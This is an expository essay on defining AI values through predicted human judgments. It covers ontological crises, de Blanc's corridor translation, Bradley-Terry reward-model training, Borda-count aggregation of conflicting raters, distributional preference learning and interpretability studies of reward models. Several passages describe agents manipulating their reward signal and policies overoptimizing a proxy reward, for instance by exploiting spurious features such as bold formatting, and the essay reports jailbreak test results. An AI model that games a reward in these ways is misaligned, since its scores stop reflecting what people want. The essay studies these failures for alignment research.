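# What Learned Reward Models Show About Defining Values by Predicted Human Judgments

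## Translating values between world models, and why reward models are evidence

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models to score responses, then train the assistant to raise its score. Reward models are also relevant to an older problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The problem is how an agent can keep its values when it changes the terms in which it describes the world. One proposal is to describe the world, before and after the change, by whatever features predict human judgments. Reward models are trained to make the same kind of prediction, so researchers can examine them to study what such a description keeps and what it drops.

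An agent's world model, often called its ontology in the literature, is the set of states or entities in which it describes its environment. A utility function assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for states the agent should bring about. If the agent adopts a better world model, its old utility function may refer to states that the new model does not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all, so the formula for the goal has nothing to take as input.

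*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the term "ontological crisis" for cases where the things we value turn out to be missing from better models of the world. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on the alignment research site Alignment Forum, gives a human example: a believer who loses faith in God has to rebuild a set of preferences, because the old aims came from a view of life that no longer holds. An artificial agent can face this problem even earlier, when it learns its first world model from experience. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the example of a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find variables in its learned model that correspond to John Smith and to his health, and there may be none.

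An engineer could avoid translating values between world models by defining utility over the agent's percepts alone, since the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the world model. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about changes in the environment, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may seek to manipulate the signal. His objection is also relevant to human judgments, which are a signal about the world and can misrepresent it.

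### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc instead proposes value translation, which means re-expressing a utility function defined over one world model in terms of another. He works with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state.

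De Blanc starts with an old model $O_0$, a new model $O_1$ and a utility function $U$ over the states of $O_0$. He looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of $O_1$ to a probability distribution over the states of $O_0$. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. To choose $\phi$, he pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as taking that action in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, for every action, and the two models should agree as far as possible about what the agent will observe. De Blanc scores each mismatch with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

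He tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four locations. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. He ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best map sent the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It sent the new middle location to the old second and third locations with probability of about one half each. Under this map, the old goal gives the new right end a utility of 1 and every other location 0, which is what most people would expect.

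The goal de Blanc chose is an easy one, though. If the agent had wanted to stand at the third of the four locations, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five locations and about 0.5 to the middle one. The right translation depends on why the agent wanted to be there. If it wanted to be one step from the right end, the fourth location is correct and the middle one should get a utility of 0. If it wanted to be two steps from the left end, the middle location is correct. The procedure can't distinguish these cases because it chooses the map using only how the two models predict movement and sight, not the utility function.

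De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, defined for only one class of world models, and too computationally demanding for large ones. Even with only nine states, his search stopped at several different local optima. He lists three open problems: what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different sizes, and when the models are continuous. To help build agents that serve human values, he also suggests studying how people re-interpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

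### Summaries that both models can compute

The right-end goal survives translation because it depends only on whether the agent is at the right end, which the agent can observe in both models. At every location in either corridor, the observation is "left end", "right end" or "neither", and a goal written in terms of those three values needs no further translation. A goal about the third location cannot be written this way, because the observation is "neither" at both the second and third locations.

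This suggests a second way to translate values between models. We can define the utility function over a summary $S$ that can be computed from a state of either model, instead of matching the states themselves. The difficulty is then choosing $S$. A coarse summary is easy to compute in both models but may omit something the agent values, while a very detailed one will include features that exist in only one of them.

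Statistics has an exact way of describing a summary that omits nothing relevant. Let $X$ be the full data and $T$ the target, the thing one wants to predict. A summary $s(X)$ is a sufficient statistic for $T$ if it predicts $T$ as well as the full data do:

$$P(T \mid X) = P(T \mid s(X)).$$

Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, because the full data are sufficient for any target. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic distinguishes two data sets only when they lead to different predictions about the target.

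The minimal summary of a record is defined only relative to a target, which is what the summary will be used to work out. Suppose the record lists which days of a week were wet and which were dry. If the target is the level of a tank that gains one centimetre on each wet day, the minimal summary is the number of wet days. It is the last entry if the target is tomorrow's weather, in a climate where tomorrow depends only on today. Neither summary can be computed from the other.

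De Blanc's corridor also has a target, the agent's future states and observations. Work on natural latents starts from prediction of the environment too. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which, if two agents make the same predictions, one agent's hidden variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Neither approach refers to what anyone values. A summary that is ideal for predicting the world can still blur a distinction that matters a great deal to a person, or consist mostly of details nobody cares about.

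The judgment target is the choice to make a representation predict only human judgments. The best argument for it starts from what the related post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls the Pointers Problem. The inputs to human values are not low-level states of the universe but latent variables in people's own world models, which are quantities that people infer rather than observe directly, such as John Smith's health. No one can list these variables completely or say how they combine, and an engineer looking at a learned world model might not recognise them. De Blanc makes the related point that a programmer can assign utilities by hand only in a world model the programmer understands, and may not understand one that an agent has learned.

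People can, however, make a great many judgments. Someone who compares two outcomes uses their own variables, whatever those are, and reports a verdict. A summary that is sufficient for the verdicts has to carry all the information through which those variables affect them, and nobody needs to name the variables first. This makes it attractive for translating between world models, where the whole difficulty was naming the variables.

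How well it works in practice is an empirical question that a corridor of four or five locations cannot settle. Reward models can provide more evidence because they apply the judgment target to ordinary language, with large networks and large numbers of human choices, and researchers can inspect them, retrain them and optimise against them. They score text rather than states of the world, which limits how far the lessons carry over, but they are the most developed example of a representation trained on human judgments.

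### How a reward model is built

Training starts with a language model writing two or more responses to each prompt, such as a question a user might ask a chat assistant. A human rater then picks the better response. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several ways of collecting these choices. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the standard recipe, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. When raters score responses from 1 to 5, most developers keep only the direction of the preference, so a 5 against a 2 is recorded the same way as a 4 against a 3. Meta tried using the size of the gap when it trained Llama 2 but dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale.

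The network is usually a language model already pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text, often with some training in following instructions as well. Developers add a small final layer to it. The network reads the prompt and one response, and the final layer turns its internal representation at the last piece of text into a single number, the reward. Lambert notes that developers commonly pass over the preference data only once, since further passes risk overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the sample and doing worse on new cases.

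The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It supposes that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ be any number, positive or negative. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

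Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the first response has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1, the predicted probability that a rater picks the first is about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so a single response's reward is meaningful only in comparison with another's.

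Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater picked the first response and about 1.31 if the rater picked the second. A surprising choice therefore moves the two rewards towards or past each other more strongly than an expected choice moves them apart. This loss is the Bradley-Terry objective, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

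The formula is a crude model of human judgment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends reading it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, valid for the kinds of responses the raters saw. On this reading, the reward represents whatever features the raters used to judge those responses. Preference labels can also come from other AI systems or automatic checks, and a network trained on another model's preferences predicts that model's judgments. Reward models therefore give the clearest evidence about the judgment target when their training labels come from people.

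### How a reward model is used

A reward model can improve a chat assistant's responses without training the assistant further. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the assistant writes $n$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Selection is stronger when $n$ is larger.

The more thorough method is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage serves as a reference. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective, in which training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

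$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL divergence between the policy and its reference copy, the measure de Blanc used to compare world models, and it penalizes the policy for moving away from its original behaviour. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, so a higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that behaviour. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is a proxy for what people want. A policy optimized too far against this proxy can score higher while its responses get no better or get worse, which is known as overoptimization.

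Learned reward models are no longer the only source of reward for language models. Lambert's September 2026 edition treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as one part of a larger set of training methods, and separately covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, explains that preference tuning relies on a learned judge, while verifiable rewards come from something like a unit test or an exact match with the known answer. Such checks suit mathematics and programming. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a recent turn to rubrics, which break the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model grades the response on each criterion, and a formula, typically a weighted sum,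 combines the scores into one reward. The reward therefore depends strongly on how good the grader is.

Shan and Shao argue for rubrics partly because nobody can easily see why a single learned score ranks one response above another. That is a fair complaint from someone training a product, but it is also why learned reward models remain the better evidence here. The author of a rubric decides in advance which distinctions count, and a unit test uses no human judgment of the response at all. A learned reward model has to infer which distinctions count from people's choices, as the judgment target requires.

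The methods also overlap in practice. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that did much to popularise verifiable rewards, combined those rewards with learned reward models for general preferences. In Shan and Shao's scheme, a reward model can score the criteria of a rubric. Lambert also reports that language models prompted to act as judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks, so developers still have practical reasons to train reward models.

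The evidence that reward models provide depends on how training turns raters' reasons into a score. Several hundred people might compare answers to a question about a medicine's side effects. Some prefer the clearer answer, some the more reassuring one, and the few who know pharmacology prefer the one that gets the dose right. The training data record which answer each person chose, but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of Bradley-Terry training, which fits the preference label without capturing which qualities decided it or how much each one counted, and so has to infer them from patterns across many similar examples. The trained model then gives each answer a single score. Which of the raters' distinctions does that score still reflect, and what determines whether a distinction is preserved?

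## Working out which distinctions a preference-prediction objective can keep

Part of the answer follows from the Bradley-Terry objective alone. In the most favourable case, a stable pool of raters makes unlimited comparisons among a fixed list of responses to one prompt, and the model can give each response any reward. The training data then contain only the share of raters who choose one response over the other in each pair. A difference between responses that doesn't change these shares cannot change the rewards.

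### When two responses get the same reward

Suppose for now that the shares fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. If a share $p$ of raters choose $y$ over $z$, rearranging the formula gives the gap between the two rewards:

$$r(y) - r(z) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The objective gives two responses $y$ and $y'$ the same reward exactly when raters choose $y$ as often as $y'$ against every alternative. If the shares are equal, both responses have the same reward gap to each alternative, and therefore the same reward. Conversely, two responses with the same reward must have the same share against every alternative.

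This makes the reward a minimal sufficient statistic for the raters' choices, apart from a constant discussed below. Any other summary that predicts those choices equally well must separate responses that raters treat differently, so it also determines the reward. The reward therefore keeps only what influences the raters' verdicts, as expected when the target is their judgments.

Distinctions that the objective drops may still matter. Suppose two answers about a medicine differ only in the dose, one correct and one dangerous. If no rater knows the right dose, the two answers get the same reward. If 5% of raters know it and always choose the correct answer, while the other 95% split evenly, the correct answer wins 52.5% of the comparisons and leads by 0.10 in reward. If 75% of raters prefer a clearly written answer to a muddled one, the clear answer leads by 1.10. The size of the lead depends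 on how many raters notice a difference and act on it, regardless of how much the wrong dose would harm the patient.

### A constant for every prompt

Only gaps between rewards count, so, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*, any reward model $r$ has a whole family of equivalents,

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ can be any number and can differ from one prompt to the next. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, never across prompts, so collecting more of these comparisons does not settle $C(x)$.

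This is often harmless. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the well-known solution to the training objective with a KL penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding $C(x)$ multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. Best-of-$n$ sampling is also unaffected because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

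The constant causes trouble when engineers combine several reward models. Suppose one model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 11 and 13. An engineer who takes the lower reward for each response, as a precaution against errors, gets 2 and 1. The second model prefers the other response, but its preference has no effect because its constant happens to be larger. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which stops the constants from drifting apart. Models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a statement is factual, do not have this problem.

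Because of the same gap, the data don't show whether any of the responses was good. A choice between two excellent answers is recorded the same way as a choice between two poor ones. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three raters judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79.4% of the prompts more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three. A label that names a single winner doesn't record this. The gap also matters for value translation, because a utility function has to rank all states of the world, whereas a model trained this way ranks only outcomes that share a starting point.

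### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out this kind of ambiguity for an agent that acts over many steps. Their reward function assigns a number to each transition from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ by an action $a$. A trajectory is a whole sequence of transitions, and its return is the sum of their rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1.

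Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function $f$ that takes the true reward function and produces the data. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are indistinguishable if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, and even with infinite data a learner could settle on either. They call the reward function partially identifiable in such cases. The ambiguity matters only if it affects what the learner wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. If $g$ is that computation, the data are good enough when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$.

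Suppose that raters compare complete trajectories and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so that they make more mistakes when two returns are close. Skalse and colleagues show that infinitely many such comparisons leave the reward of any transition that the agent can never reach completely open. They also leave room for what the field calls potential shaping. Pick a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward with

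$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. The return therefore changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $\Phi(s_0)$ is the number for the starting state. If raters compare trajectories with different starting states, $\Phi(s_0)$ has to be the same for all of those states. If they compare only trajectories that start in the same state, it can vary with the starting state, just as the constant $C(x)$ can vary with the prompt.

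Neither freedom affects which policy is best in the environment that the trajectories came from, since all trajectories from a given start change by the same amount. Noisy comparisons are therefore enough to find an optimal policy there. Perfectly consistent raters can be less informative. For example, a rater who never makes a mistake ranks three outcomes with returns of 1, 2 and 10 the same way as three with returns of 1, 9 and 10. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst should gamble in the first case, where the gamble's expected return is 5.5 against 2, and decline in the second, where it is 5.5 against 9. Bradley-Terry raters reveal the difference because they mistakenly prefer 9 to 10 far more often than 2 to 10.

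Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the raters' noise and on the data arising in the way the learner assumes. It also depends on the environment staying the same. If a new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward there mostly reflects the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another. (They prove a harsher result for small changes in how the environment behaves, but that proof covers sources such as expert demonstrations, not comparisons of trajectories.) An agent that adopts a new world model is in a similar position, because some states in its new description may not correspond to anything raters compared.

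### Hidden context and Borda count

In the cases so far, a single reward function has explained every rater's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study cases where it can't. They use the term hidden context for any information that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, since developers usually pool the data anonymously. Other examples are the instructions a rater followed and passing lapses of judgment.

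One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college, whose developers ask users which answers they prefer. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on these preferences lowers the reward for answers that mention the grant. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who needed to know about it.

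The first-order condition of the objective shows how training combines such conflicting choices. At the best-fitting rewards, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which means that for every response $a$

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

Here $p(a,c)$ is the share of raters who choose $a$ over $c$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. The right side is $a$'s total win rate against the alternatives, and the left side is the total that the fitted model predicts. Training makes these totals match, even where the model gets individual pairs wrong. Adding one half to each side, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response. So a response with a larger total always gets a larger reward.

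Ranking candidates by their total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 60% of raters and beats C with 60%, for a total of 1.2. B beats A with 40% and C with everyone, for a total of 1.4. C beats A with 40% and never beats B, for a total of 0.4. The fitted model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. Solving the equations with C's reward set to 0 gives B a reward of 1.55 and A a reward of 1.24. The model's predictions for individual pairs are some way off:

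| Pair | Share of raters who choose the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A against C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B against C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick the Condorcet winner among the known defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

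The result also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In the example, B leads only because it does so well against C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, A comes first, even though the raters' preferences are the same. At exactly a fifth, A and B get the same reward. So once raters disagree, the merging rule changes, and two responses merge when their average win rates are equal, even if their win rates against particular alternatives are very different. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever the preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting rewards depend on the sampling distribution.

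Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could happen with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer, and computed Borda rankings under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution altered the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. They calculated these rankings from survey answers rather than training reward models, but the results suggest that the effect can occur without contrived preferences.

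### Is Borda count a bad way to combine judgments?

That depends on what the developer wants. In the example, B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability, and they report the standard complaint that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with three equal groups of readers, in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda count puts the medium summary first, although the short and long ones have higher average utility. The Borda count can also rank a good compromise too low. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the option with the highest total utility is never the best for any single query, and the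 Borda count ranks it below another option.

A developer might want the average utility across raters instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover it from comparisons, however many there are. In the A, B, C example, the 40% give the same comparisons whether they find A slightly worse than the others or disastrous, but the average is different in the two cases. The average also isn't obviously the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it gives great weight to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

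All these results assume that each response can have its own reward, independent of the others. A real network computes every reward with the same weights, so it can lose distinctions on which all raters agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models made by training only the final layer of a pretrained network. For some sets of responses and raters, every rater prefers one response to another, but the fitted model ranks the pair the other way round because other comparisons dominate the fit. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common, and developers often train the rest of the network as well.

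### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a range of possible rewards for each response. In the simpler of their two versions, each response $a$ gets a normal distribution with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$. The predicted probability that a rater chooses $a$ over $b$ is the chance that a draw from the first distribution exceeds a draw from the second:

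$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. The other version chooses a fixed row of reward values and learns a probability for each. Ordinary training turns out to be a special case: *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from this kind of model under particular assumptions about the distributions.

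They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one part of the data, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other they chose the less harmful one. A model trained on both parts together isn't told which instruction applied, so the instruction is hidden context. The researchers measured how much of the variation in reward came from the responses rather than from hidden context, and the method detected the conflict between the two instructions without any label. With normal distributions, the responses accounted for a proportion of 0.89 in the helpfulness data, 0.77 in the harmlessness data, and 0.53 in the two combined.

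The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed reward values did so 32.1% of the time by default, but only 13.4% of the time when the researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1% point of each distribution instead of the middle. This ranking penalizes a harmful response that scores well on helpfulness and badly on safety, because its distribution is wide and extends to very low values. It was slightly less accurate at picking the more helpful response on ordinary prompts, at 66.2% against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

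Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open whether the learned distribution matches the real spread of opinion. In the A, B, C example, the normal version can fit all three shares almost perfectly by giving B and C narrow distributions, with B slightly above C, and giving A a very wide one with a higher mean. That correctly marks A as the response that divides the raters. But the fit is just as good if A's distribution is twice as wide and its mean is twice as far above B's, so the comparisons show that raters disagree about A but not how strongly.

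Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. When comparisons are anonymous, no M-estimator, a class that includes most practical training methods, can reliably estimate how much the difference between two rewards varies across raters. They propose recording which pairs of labels came from the same person, which in theory is a simple way to let a model estimate the variation. Other researchers learn several rewards. *MiCRo* (2025), for instance, treats the raters as a mixture of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, and lets the proportions of the groups depend on the prompt.

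### Three ways to lose a distinction

An *unjudged distinction* is a difference that does not affect raters' choices. For example, two computer programs might look equally good to every rater although one has a security flaw that none of them would spot. More comparisons from the same raters can't help, because the flaw doesn't affect how often they choose each program. A richer model output can't help either, because the two programs would get identical distributions. Different raters could find the flaw, and so could the same raters with better tools, such as a program that scans for flaws. Either change alters whose judgments the model predicts or the conditions under which people make them, which the phrase "human judgments" does not specify.

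An *averaged-out distinction* is one that raters respond to in conflicting ways, so a single score keeps only an aggregate of their responses. If half the raters want a brief summary and half want a detailed one, the two summaries may get the same reward. Collecting more comparisons only makes the aggregate more precise, and changing the raters only produces a different aggregate. The right fix is to have the model output a distribution or several rewards instead of one score, but this requires data that show which choices came from the same rater.

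Those links also help distinguish these two losses. An even split among raters can mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal camps hold strong, opposite views. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater cannot separate these situations, but two per rater can under fairly mild conditions. The simplest check is to give the same people the same choice again, because indifferent raters repeat their answer about half the time and committed raters almost always do.

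An *untested distinction* is one that no comparison in the training data isolates. If the better-argued response is also the longer one in every pair, a model that rewards length predicts the choices as well as one that rewards good argument. Length is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the judgments but isn't what raters care about. More pairs of the same kind can't separate the two models. That takes pairs that break the link, such as a short, well-argued response against a long, weak one, and the existing raters can judge these. A distribution of rewards doesn't replace the missing pairs, because it describes disagreement among raters, not gaps in the data.

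The prompt constant and the rewards of transitions that no trajectory reaches are also untested distinctions. When a distinction is untested, pretraining and the details of training determine which features the network uses. Researchers can find out which ones only by examining trained models, or by comparing several that learned from the same judgments.

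## Finding out what a trained reward model rewards

Reward models are convenient to examine because they output a single number. A researcher can score any answer, change something about it and score it again, or trace the score back through the network's layers.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, started with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each of ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every possible one-token answer. A token is a word or word fragment from the fixed list that a language model reads and writes. The list has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

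Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The smaller one, built on Gemma 2, ranked "LOVE" first, followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The other, built on Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both top choices are reasonable guesses about what people value, and probably no training comparison set love against freedom.

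To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 subjects. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. On average, the models scored 0.29 against the human ranking and 0.55 against each other. Leaving ties aside, this means a model ordered about 65% of pairs as people did and about 78% as another model did. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one put "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

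EloEverything's users are volunteers who see pictures and give their own opinions, so some differences between their ranking and the models' matter little. For example, the users put "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. Other differences are more worrying. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the users but 6,591st on average among the models. In the one-token test, the Llama 3.2 model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. When the researchers searched for low-scoring answers of several tokens, they found "Jews" in answers to questions about both the greatest and the worst thing ever.

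Christian and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to be harmless. If the names of these groups appear mostly in hateful answers that raters rejected, the name alone predicts rejection. The name would then be a spurious feature, since the raters objected to the hatred. Developers document their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm this.

When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead, words with negative meanings scored higher, so the models do respond to the question. But the rewards for "worst" were not simply the rewards for "best" in reverse. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, as code fragments should. "Sonder" scored well on both, and so did evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible". The Bradley-Terry objective doesn't link the two questions, because they are different prompts.

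Framing also affected how sensitive the models were to differences in sentiment. For "best", the reward rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst", it changed more steeply among negative words in only five. Developers usually ask raters which response is better, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where harmful content is found.

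Common words also scored higher than rare ones in all ten models on the "best" question and in seven on the "worst". Common words tend to be positive, and after the researchers controlled for sentiment, the effect appeared in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A preference for common words might come from pretraining.

A superficial feature such as formatting can change a reward substantially. In the multi-token search, the small Gemma model gave "LOVE" a reward of 4.56 as an answer to the "greatest" question, and 9.05 with the asterisks for bold type around it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a prediction that 99% of raters would choose the version with asterisks.

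These tests use one-word answers and strings of asterisks, which are unlike the ordinary responses that raters compared, so an exhaustive search mainly shows how the reward model extrapolates. The search finds surprises that nobody would have thought to test, but it can't show which qualities the model relies on when it scores a normal paragraph.

### Features with names

A second method is to examine the network's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces when the network processes a response. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable kind of text, so researchers can name them.

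Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a sparse autoencoder into a reward model, which they call SARM. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model as it read 50 million passages of web text, using only the last token of each sentence to capture the meaning of the whole. For the larger model, this turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. They then discarded the later layers, gave each feature a weight, and trained the weights and the remaining layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective. The reward is

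$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i\, w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response and $w_i$ is its weight. A feature with a positive weight raises the reward whenever it is active, and one with a negative weight lowers it.

Some of the features that Zhang and colleagues present are sensible things to reward or penalise. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of $+8.0 \times 10^{-4}$, and one for ethical considerations has $+7.1 \times 10^{-4}$. A feature for derogatory or offensive text has $-8.3 \times 10^{-4}$, and one for harmful advice has $-8.8 \times 10^{-4}$.

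The names are less reliable than the weights, because GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote them after reading passages that activate each feature. One of the three passages shown for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions. If that line is typical, part of the feature's weight rewards politeness. The passages for the "derogatory" feature include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice on living under an alias, yet GPT-4o's description mentions no significant exceptions. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar automatic method with manual labels and found agreement between 0.45 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

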